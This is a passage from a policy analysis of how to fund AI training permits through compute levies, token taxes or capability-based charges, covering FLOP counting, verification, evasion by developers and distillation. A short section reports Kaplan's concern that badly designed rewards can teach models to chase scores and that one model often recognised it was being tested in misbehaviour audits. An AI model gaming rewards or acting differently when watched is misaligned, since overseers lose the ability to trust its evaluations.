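A government could try to hold the levy at a fixed percentage of compute costs by linking it to a published price. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily US rental prices for four Nvidia chips, but not for the chips that Google and Amazon design. Sources disagree about how quickly prices have risen. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that B200 rents more than doubled during 2026, while the figures UDN cites show a rise of perhaps 15% by August.

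Over time, chips provide more compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016. Under cost recovery this doesn't matter much, because the rate falls as developers use more compute. But a corrective levy fixed in law as a dollar amount per FLOP would take a growing share of training costs until legislators changed it.

A corrective levy would also start at a much higher rate. To add 10% to the cost of training, it would have to be $22.5 million per 10^26 FLOP. If the four developers trained as much as before, they would owe $2.25 billion, more than 22 times the regulator's budget.

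### All of the compute or only the excess

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, 1% above the threshold. If the levy applies to all the compute in a model that needs a permit, the developer owes $1.01 million. If it applies only to the compute above the threshold, the developer owes $10,000.

Under the first rule, the bill jumps by $1 million at the threshold. At this rate the jump probably changes few decisions, since $1 million would pay for less than half a percent more training in a run of that size. At the corrective rate above, the jump would be $22.5 million, and a developer planning a run slightly over the threshold would have a good reason to stay below it.

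Charging only the excess removes the jump but leaves less compute to charge. In the flat-fee example, A trained four models in the year, B three, C one and D two. Exempting the first 10^26 FLOP of each model leaves 9 × 10^27 FLOP, so the rate has to rise to $1.11 per 10^20 FLOP to raise the same total. D's bill falls from $3 million to $1.1 million, because the exemption covers two thirds of its compute. A, B and C make up the difference, paying $51.1 million, $35.6 million and $12.2 million.

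### Two ways to count a training run

A developer can calculate training compute from the design of the model or from the chips it used.

The design method starts from the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the tokens (the words and parts of words in the training data). For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The computer then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. For most language models:

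training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run in seconds. If 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second run for 100 days at 35% utilisation, they perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

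Real estimates seldom agree this well. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. On a bill the size of A's, that difference is worth $20 million.

The design formula is fairly reliable. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation that allows for long training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula must use the number of active parameters. The regulator would also have to know the size of the model and of its training data, which developers often keep secret. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because chip numbers and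 running times are less sensitive, but they ask developers to report figures from both methods.

### How utilisation changes the bill

The weak point of the hardware method is utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips to finish. Large language-model runs typically achieve 20% to 60% of peak speed. The table shows the same 20,000 chips running for the same 100 days.

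| Assumed utilisation | Training compute | Levy on all compute | Levy on the excess only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.97 × 10^26 FLOP | None, no permit needed | None |
| 30% | 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP | $1.04 million | $0.04 million |
| 35% | 1.21 × 10^26 FLOP | $1.21 million | $0.21 million |
| 40% | 1.38 × 10^26 FLOP | $1.38 million | $0.38 million |

Charging only for compute above the threshold makes the levy more sensitive to measurement errors for models near the threshold. If the developer of such a model assumes 30% chip utilisation instead of 35%, a levy on all compute falls by 14%, but a levy on the excess can fall by more than 80%.

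Comparing the two methods is a weaker check than it seems, because engineers usually calculate utilisation with the design formula. They use the formula to convert the tokens a cluster processes per second into FLOP, then divide by the chips' peak speed. If a developer puts that figure into the hardware method, the result will match the design method's, including any mistake about the size of the model. An independent check would need activity logs from the chips or records of the electricity they used.

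### What goes into the count

The most detailed official rules for counting compute are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which cover the AI Act's thresholds. As a general rule, a developer counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues, whose study helped inform the Commission, would count a little less.

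| Compute spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning updates | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | Leave out | Leave out |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
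| Testing the finished model | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | Leave out | Leave out |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission expects the developer to count the compute used to generate all 100.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar question. The model attempts a task many times, and the developer updates it to favour the attempts that scored well. The attempts can take much more compute than the updates. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each practice move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the practice games depended on the state of the model at the time and would have been much less useful for training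 another model.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pretraining, because later training usually used about 1% as much compute and other companies often did it. The largest ordinary case they knew of was 14%. Their argument has weakened, because DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of its compute after pretraining, according to Erben and colleagues.

Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining, 0.2 × 10^26 to generate private data and 0.6 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. A levy on pretraining alone would be $1.2 million, and a levy on all the compute the Commission counts would be $2 million. Including experiments, which use most of a typical developer's research compute, could make the levy several times larger.

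Under cost recovery, a broader definition of compute doesn't necessarily make anyone pay more. If it raised every developer's compute count by two thirds, the rate would fall by two fifths and the bills would stay the same. The definition changes what developers pay when they train in different ways, and a developer that relied heavily on reinforcement learning would prefer a levy on pretraining alone.

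The guidelines don't specifically mention a full-scale run that a developer abandons. Such a run produces no released model, so its compute probably counts as helping only through "lessons learnt by humans", which developers may leave out. Leaving it out is harder to justify for a permit that covers training, because the regulator would already have reviewed the plan and a corrective levy should cover any danger that arose during the run.

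### Number precision

Computers can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed of a chip. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, however many bits it uses. Erben and colleagues agree, because two models trained with the same number of operations, one at 16 bits and the other at 32, perform almost equally well.

A developer using the hardware method has to choose the peak speed for the precision it used. If it trained in 8 bits but entered the 16-bit speed, it would report half the true compute and pay half the levy. Some chips also run two jobs at once at different precisions, and their logs can't separate the jobs. Here Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the lowest precision, and so the highest speed. This is cautious for a threshold, but under a levy it would overcharge the developer.

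### A tolerance designed for thresholds

The European Commission lets developers choose how to estimate compute if they document their assumptions and believe the true figure is within 30% of the one they report. It adopted this margin partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training ends. Its worked examples assume 50% utilisation instead of using a measured figure.

If a permit law copied this tolerance, a developer whose run actually took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could report 0.97 × 10^26, the figure for 28% utilisation, and avoid needing a permit while staying within the margin.

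Large developers would gain more from the margin. Developer A, which used 5 × 10^27 FLOP, could report 3.85 × 10^27. Under cost recovery, its bill would fall from $50 million to $43.5 million if the others reported accurately. B would pay $4.5 million more, C $1.6 million more and D $0.4 million more. The guidelines don't allow a developer to choose a low figure on purpose, but this would be difficult to prove.

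Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap between the two methods as a sign that a developer had broken the rules. This makes sense for thresholds, which usually differ by a factor of ten, but an official collecting a levy would have to settle disputes over differences of 10% or 20%.

They also suggest averaging the two estimates. They recommend the geometric mean in the main text of their study and the harmonic mean in its annex, but the two means differ by less than 2% when one estimate is 1.4 times the other. Averaging would reduce disputes over method, though a developer could still lower its bill by understating one estimate. A regulator could charge on the higher estimate unless the developer explained the gap.

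### Checking the count

A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer rented, which model and for how long, because it bills for them. For a run on rented chips, those records would confirm every input to the hardware method except utilisation.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a way to deal with a missing figure of this kind, though for a tax on AI use. Cloud companies would check what AI companies report. If the check failed, the tax authority would apply a standard rate based on average use, an idea taken from Norway. If that failed too, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings.

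A training levy could assume 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, unless the developer used reliable logs to show that its utilisation was lower. In the example of 20,000 chips, the developer would owe $2.07 million by default. A developer at 35% would save about $860,000 by producing the logs.

Cloud records would not always give a reliable count. Google owns its chips, so it would be checking the count for its own levy. A developer could also spread its work over several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of it. Erben and colleagues say that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would need help from other governments to obtain the records. Erben and colleagues also doubt that the AI Act gives regulators the power to demand this information.

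Regulators could also compare the reported compute with electricity use, or protect employees who expose false figures. Another check is to compare the reported compute with the model's test results, since a model that performs far better than its reported compute suggests may have used more. An unusually efficient developer could get the same results, so regulators could use this comparison to open an investigation but not to calculate the levy.

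Chips might eventually report the computing they do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes power meters that detect tampering and could be added to existing equipment, and future chips that could certify properties of a training run without revealing the model. Among the experts consulted for the brief, the most optimistic thought that bringing such hardware to production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. But they were considering checks between rival countries. A tax office inspecting domestic companies can demand documents and prosecute false statements, so it could probably manage with simpler technology.

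### A deposit and a settlement

Because nobody knows the exact compute until training ends, a government could collect the levy in stages, following the reporting steps that Erben and colleagues recommend. Under their proposal, a developer would notify the regulator when it decides how much compute to use, typically three to four weeks before training. It would send more details when training ends and again when the model is final.

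Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and pays a $1.2 million deposit. According to its logs, the run took 1.38 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the developer pays another $180,000. Reinforcement learning before release uses a further 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP and adds $600,000 to the bill. If the developer had stopped the run early, it would have received a refund for the compute it didn't use.

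The deposit gives the regulator money before it begins reviewing the model and reduces the risk that a failed start-up leaves a debt. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which compute providers, before giving a developer access to large amounts of computing, confirm that it has notified the authorities. The providers could ask for proof of the deposit at the same time.

Under cost recovery, the final rate depends on how much compute all the developers use that year. If the four developers used 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP instead of the expected 10^28, the rate would fall from $1 to 80 cents per 10^20 FLOP. Developer A would get back $10 million of the $50 million it paid, if its own forecast was correct. To discourage low forecasts, the regulator could charge interest on any shortfall.

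Some developers may move to continuous training, with no clear start or end. They could pay quarterly on the compute used since the last bill, much as they already pay cloud companies.

### Is it fair to pay by compute?

A compute levy is fair in that developers pay in proportion to the scale of their training. C has to pay it before C has any customers, and D pays an eighth of what it would under an equal flat fee.

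The levy matches the cost of review less well. At the earlier estimate of $1.25 million per review, the regulator would spend $5 million reviewing A's four models and $2.5 million reviewing D's two. A's levy is ten times the cost of its reviews, while D's is only 1.2 times. Most of the regulator's budget goes on shared work, so A's levy isn't necessarily too high, but the regulator couldn't justify it by the cost of A's reviews.

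Compute is also only a rough guide to risk. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A developer that used 5% more compute to get the benefit of a fivefold increase would pay only 5% more.

Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an extreme case. One late stage of its training, which taught it to produce answers that people prefer, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The levy on that stage would be $5. The gain was modest and doesn't suggest any danger, but it shows how little compute a measurable improvement can take.

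A government could charge more per FLOP for larger models to reflect their greater risk. Sammet and Wale, who proposed an early tax on training to slow progress towards human-level AI, considered steeply rising rates but preferred a proportional one. In their example, a fee of $1 trillion is meant to make a dangerous model unaffordable, but a breakthrough then halves the number of parameters such a model needs. A proportional fee would still be $500 billion, while a steeply rising one might fall to almost nothing.

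A reader's comment on their proposal questioned the comparison with carbon taxes. A thousand drivers do roughly a thousand times the harm of one, but the first company to build a more capable model probably adds more risk than the companies that later match it. The reader suggested charging only for models above a set fraction of the largest model's size, such as 30%. Such a levy would fall mostly on companies at the frontier, and it would make a developer's bill depend on how much its rivals had disclosed about their models.

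### Token taxes

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP. Their token tax is a percentage surcharge on the price of access to AI models. It would apply only to sales to final consumers by companies above a revenue threshold. They want the tax to replace revenue that governments may lose if AI displaces workers, and to give a share of the proceeds to countries where people use AI but no company develops it.

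They accept that FLOP may be easier to audit, but their main objection is that it is an unstable measure of the work AI replaces. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then finds a way to produce the same tokens with half the FLOP. The model does the same job, but a FLOP tax raises half as much.

Their own proposal, a percentage of the price, only partly avoids this problem, because it would raise less after the improvement if the developer passed on its savings to customers. A fixed amount per token would raise the same sum as before.

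A similar objection does apply to a training levy. If better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with half the compute, its bill halves, although any danger from the model's abilities stays the same. But token sales are no better a guide to that danger, and C, which sells no tokens, would pay nothing under a token tax. For a training permit, a token tax would work much like a turnover charge on AI sales, except that it would leave out sales to business customers.

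Irwin and colleagues are concerned with jobs and public revenue, so charging for the use of a model makes sense for them. A government that wants to pay for checks during training, or to make very large runs more expensive, needs a charge that applies before anyone uses the model. Irwin and colleagues say the two taxes could be combined.

A tax on training tokens would apply early enough but would ignore the size of the model. Training a model with 10^12 parameters takes about 100 times as much compute as training one with 10^10 parameters on the same text, yet both developers would owe the same tax. Sammet and Wale avoided this by multiplying the amount of training data by the number of parameters, which for most language models comes very close to a compute levy.

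## How could developers cut a compute bill without training weaker models?

A developer can evade part of a compute levy by hiding compute, which is illegal. It can avoid part of the levy by arranging its work so that the rules leave some compute out, which may be legal but uses as much compute as before. It can also become more efficient, so that it needs less compute. A government that wants AI companies to use less electricity should welcome efficiency gains, but one that worries about dangerous models should not, because the developer then pays a smaller levy for a model that is just as capable.

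### Is the bill worth avoiding?

At the cost-recovery rate of $1 million per 10^26 FLOP, the levy adds about 0.4% to the cost of training. Developer A's bill is $50 million, which it earns in about nine hours, so it would not redesign its training to save that much. But relabelling some compute in a report costs almost nothing, and a small part of $50 million would pay for a lot of legal advice. At this rate, the regulator should expect developers to argue about definitions more than they change how they train.

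At the corrective rate of $22.5 million per 10^26 FLOP, A would owe more than $1.1 billion, so even expensive ways of avoiding the levy could save more than they cost.

### Hidden and relabelled compute

A developer could leave one of its clusters out of its report, or divide a run among cloud companies that don't compare records. If officials catch one case in five and make the developer repay the levy, cheating would still save it money on average unless the fine were more than four times the unpaid amount. A fixed maximum fine is a weak deterrent for the largest companies. New York's attorney general can seek at most $1 million for a first violation, and A would save that much by hiding 2% of its compute.

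Relabelling training as research is harder to punish. The European Commission's counting rules leave out exploratory research, and final training runs made up only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so most of a developer's compute is already outside the count. A developer could call the first month of a training run an experiment and then decide to continue it. That month should count, because the finished model depends on it, but the regulator would have to know that the developer had kept the weights.

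Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced this problem while designing limits on the compute that companies use to improve AI. They wanted a definition that would still work if companies reframed their activities to escape it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They would exempt some safety and product work and disregard activities that use very little compute, but they think it is better to count too much than too little.

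Their preference for overcounting suits a levy even better than a limit, because a wrong classification could stop a project under a limit but would add about 0.4% to its compute costs under a cost-recovery levy.

### Splitting one project into several

Splitting a training run saves money only if the law exempts some compute for each model or each company. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and a sister company trains it further with another 0.9 × 10^26. Each company stays below the threshold, but the finished model took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

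Developers could easily split a model's training between two companies, since they already build new models by continuing to train old ones. New York's RAISE Act largely prevents this from working, because it counts the original run together with later training. The amended text published by the New York State Senate also defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the office could probably treat the two companies as one developer.

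A developer could instead train two separate models, one for coding and one for everything else, and send each question to the right one. The law would count them separately, which is fair because neither model has learned from all the compute.

Splitting matters most if the levy applies only to compute above 10^26 FLOP. The earlier example of such a levy charged $1.11 million per 10^26 FLOP, so each extra exemption saves the developer that much. If A registered eight models instead of four, it would save about $4.4 million. The regulator could prevent this by giving each corporate group one exemption a year, however many models it trains, or by charging for all the compute in every model that needs a permit.

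### Training abroad

A developer can rent chips in another country and use them remotely. Chinese laboratories already rent compute abroad, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes, although their aim is to get chips, not to avoid a levy.

A developer saves money by moving its training when the levy is larger than the extra cost of training elsewhere. The table uses the earlier estimate of $225 million per 10^26 FLOP. Its last column assumes that the four invented developers would stay and train as much as before.

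| Extra cost of training abroad | Levy per 10^26 FLOP at which moving breaks even | Yearly receipts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.25 million | $225 million |
| 5% | $11.25 million | $1.1 billion |
| 10% | $22.5 million | $2.25 billion |

No source gives a measured figure for the first column, and it would vary between companies. Even at 1%, the levy would have to be more than twice the cost-recovery rate before any company moved. Differences in chip prices matter far more than the levy. The August market price of an Nvidia B200 and the price that Nebius charged from October differed by at least $2.70 an hour, about a hundred times the levy on an hour's training. A conglomerate that already has data centres in several countries is the most likely to move, because it may be able to shift a run at almost no cost.

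A law can deal with training abroad by charging for a model wherever the developer trained it. The RAISE Act covers models deployed or operating in New York as well as those developed there, so Developer A would still owe its share if it trained abroad and sold access to New Yorkers. Developer C has no customers, so if it trained abroad and its staff in New York didn't use the model, the state couldn't charge it. A government that counts foreign compute should also credit any levy the developer has paid elsewhere on the same training run, or two governments could each charge for it in full.

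### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, gives a new model abilities that took far more compute to develop in the original model. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had reported three Chinese companies for using more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic treated this as a breach of its terms of service.

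In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it shortened development and cut spending on training. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also consider DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million incomplete because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

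China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was "a common practice" among AI companies, including American ones, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

People disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories keep up with American ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP, which starts from the leading American laboratories having about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, and IFP thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk's writer suspects that the total benefit of following the leaders is larger, because followers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later and copy methods that already work. Anthropic also credits Chinese companies' talent and use of loopholes in American export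 controls.

If IFP is right, distillation is worth roughly a fourfold increase in compute, since half of a 13-month lead corresponds to the square root of a 16-fold compute advantage. A distiller would then owe about a quarter of the levy that a developer without a teacher would owe for a similar model. This conversion is rough because IFP compared total compute, not the compute in particular training runs.

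Charging for the compute used to generate the teacher's answers would barely change the bill. Suppose the teacher has a trillion active parameters and the distiller collects 100 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating them takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the levy is $2,000. Most of the answers' value comes from the teacher's training, which its developer may already have paid for.

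The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 counted some models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models themselves. The amended definition doesn't mention distillation, so a distilled model now counts only if its own training compute exceeds the threshold. At $225 million per 10^26 FLOP, DeepSeek's $5.6 million would buy about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth of that threshold.

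Restoring the old wording would require the distiller to hold a permit, but its compute levy would still be tiny. The office would also have to prove that distillation took place, and the company that owns the teacher model has the best evidence. The remedies now under discussion are mostly outside permit law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are possible, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Developers have also begun hiding their models' full reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

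A levy at the cost-recovery rate would have little influence on any of this, because companies distil to save chips and months of work.

### More computation at the time of use

A developer can train a smaller model and use more computation to answer each question, for example by having the model write out more intermediate reasoning or make several attempts. The model is weaker, but its answers may be as good as a larger model's. A training levy doesn't apply to the extra computation.

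OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes this written reasoning as bringing a "drastic increase in capabilities". Developers mostly get that increase by using reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and the compute for this training counts under the EU and New York rules. The compute the model later uses to reason for its users does not.

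Whether training with less compute and generating longer answers saves money depends on how many answers the model gives. Suppose a developer cuts a training run by 10^26 FLOP and makes up for it with 1,000 extra tokens in each answer. With a trillion active parameters, each answer takes another 2 × 10^15 FLOP, so 50 billion answers use up the saving. A service that gives a billion answers a day would reach that total in 50 days. A laboratory whose staff ask for a million answers a day would take well over a century, though a large team of AI agents could shorten that a great deal.

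The shift makes most sense for a developer like C, which has no customers and may want a powerful model only for its own research. A government could respond by also charging for the compute used to run models. That would fall heavily on popular services, since OpenAI spent about half its compute on serving users in 2025. Charging only for very large internal uses would target the problem more closely, but the regulator would need logs of what a company does with its own model, because cloud invoices don't show this.

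### Better algorithms and a drifting threshold

Efficiency gains are the largest of these effects and involve no misconduct. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) also reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and synthetic data.

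This reverses what Anthropic expected less than two years earlier. In March 2025 it told the blogger Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that later models would be much bigger. Since then, the company's best released score on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number combining many tests, has risen from 140.5 to 179.4.

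By IFP's figures, 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months of progress, so a year of progress is worth roughly 13 times as much compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, which leaves about a threefold yearly gain from better methods.

The recent rate is probably faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the evaluator METR studied Anthropic and found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*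 reports that one METR employee, speaking personally, said a very large part of the acceleration seems to be better compute efficiency. Single gains can also be large. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that its pretraining is more than ten times as efficient as that of leading models with public weights.

The table starts with a model that needs 10^27 FLOP to train in the year a law takes effect. It shows the compute needed to train an equally capable model in later years and the levy on that compute at $1 million per 10^26 FLOP. The faster case assumes that methods improve threefold every six months instead of every year, which is ninefold a year.

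| Years after the law | Threefold a year | Levy | Ninefold a year | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 FLOP | $10 million | 10^27 FLOP | $10 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | $3.3 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | $1.1 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | $1.1 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | None |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | None | 1.4 × 10^24 | None |

A corrective levy meant to reflect the danger of a given capability would have to triple its rate each year in the slower case and raise it ninefold in the faster one. Under cost recovery the rate adjusts automatically, but only developers that still need a permit share the cost. If A kept every model below 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic mostly has, it would pay nothing despite its $50 billion of revenue, and B, C and D would cover the whole $100 million by paying $70 million, $24 million and $6 million. New York's definition partly prevents this, because a company that "has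 trained" even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer.

Legislators could lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to 机器之心. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a threshold that tracked that capability would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about two years. But companies keep training more models at every size, so legislators would have to raise the threshold to keep the number of payers steady. They have to choose whether to hold the capability or the number of payers fixed.

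A regulator could update the figure each year using an Epoch AI method that compares capability scores with training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

### Charging by capability instead

A government could charge for what a model can do instead of the compute used to train it, and a measure proposed by OpenAI might work for this. In November 2026, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the measure eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. They proposed limits rather than a price, but a permit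 charge could use the same measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, the pretraining loss:

loss = the average, over all tokens, of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor a loss of zero. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

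Suppose a government charged $1 million for every 0.01 by which a model's loss fell below 0.90. A developer that found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute would owe as much as before. Training abroad or calling part of the run an experiment wouldn't reduce the charge either. The table applies this hypothetical charge to the companies' published losses and lists each model's score on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

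| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 | None |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | $2.4 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | $13.9 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | $66.3 million |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have similar capability scores, yet one would owe almost five times as much as the other. The companies measured their losses on different text, and OpenAI used its own internal code. Pachocki acknowledges that this makes it difficult to compare laboratories, and hopes that more openness will lead to a common method. A regulator could write its own test text and keep it secret, but it would need access to each model as it was before reinforcement learning.

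Even under a common test, GPT-4.5 would pay and the more capable o3 would not (first two rows), because o3 owes much of its ability to reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026) made this objection, among others, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December reply to OpenAI that also gave Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own.

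Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure with almost no downside. A developer could change how it finishes pretraining, add a second training objective, or leave the model unfamiliar with the format of the test text. Each could worsen the reported loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. A charge would tempt developers more than a distant limit does, since every 0.01 increase in the reported loss would save them money.

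Such a charge would also push developers towards smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misbehaviour, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

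The right price per 0.01 of loss would also change over time. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the limit of what anyone can predict. METR's figures suggest the link between loss and ability is unstable in another way. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in its capability scores.

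Kaplan would give more weight to tests of the finished model. To lower its score on those tests, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. A charge based on this score would also reach distilled models and those that gain most from longer reasoning. But Pachocki argued for perplexity partly because ordinary tests stop being useful, since models had largely mastered the benchmarks of the GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4. The regulator would have to keep replacing the tests and decide each time how much to charge per point on the new scale.

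## Would an auction or a mixed charge work better than a single method?

With a flat fee, a turnover charge or a compute levy, the government sets the fee or rate and developers decide how much to train. It could instead cap total training compute each year and auction tradable permits for it, so that bids determine the price. Or it could combine two charges so that each makes up for some of the other's faults.

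### Fixing the price or fixing the amount

If a government knew exactly what compute was worth to developers, a levy and a cap would give the same result, because it could set either the price or the total amount of compute and predict the other. If its estimate is wrong, a levy will lead to more or less compute than it expected, while a cap will lead to a higher or lower permit price.

The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out in 1974 which of these errors costs society less. Restated for compute, the result is:

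advantage of a levy = σ² × (V − H) ÷ (2 × V²)

V is how steeply the value of extra compute to developers falls as they use more, H is how steeply the harm from extra compute rises, and σ² is the variance of the government's error in estimating the value to developers. The levy is better than the cap if V is larger than H, and worse if V is smaller.

Suppose the four invented developers would use 10^28 FLOP without a charge, and a 10% rise in training costs would cut their use by 10%. The government wants them to use 9 × 10^27 FLOP in total. It can charge $225 million per 10^27 FLOP, the corrective rate used earlier, or sell permits for 9 × 10^27 FLOP and expect the same price. Then new methods make every 10^27 FLOP worth $225 million more to developers than the government thought. Under the levy, they use 10^28 FLOP, while under the cap they stay at 9 × 10^27 and the permit price doubles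 to $450 million.

The table shows the cost of each error, compared with the total the government would have chosen if it had known. In both rows, extra compute causes $225 million of harm per 10^27 FLOP at the original target.

| Harm beyond the target | Best total | Loss under the levy | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $225 million per 10^27 FLOP | 10 × 10^27 FLOP | None | $112.5 million |
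| Rises by $900 million for each further 10^27 FLOP | 9.2 × 10^27 FLOP | $360 million | $22.5 million |

Nobody has measured either slope for AI training. In Weitzman's example of a steep slope, harm rises sharply around the level of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming. If a dangerous ability appears at around a certain scale of training, harm would also rise sharply there, which favours a cap. But the scale that matters would probably be that of a single run, and a cap on the industry's total wouldn't stop one developer from reaching it.

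The government would still have to estimate harm if it held an auction. The bids would show what developers will pay for compute, but not how much harm that compute might do, and Weitzman points out that choosing the right quantity takes the same information as choosing the right price.

Weitzman found that the advantage of prices over quantity limits grows with the number of producers whose costs vary independently, because under a single price the producers who can cut back most cheaply make most of the reductions. There are few frontier developers, and they use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. Developers would also face a single price under tradable permits, which removes most of this advantage.

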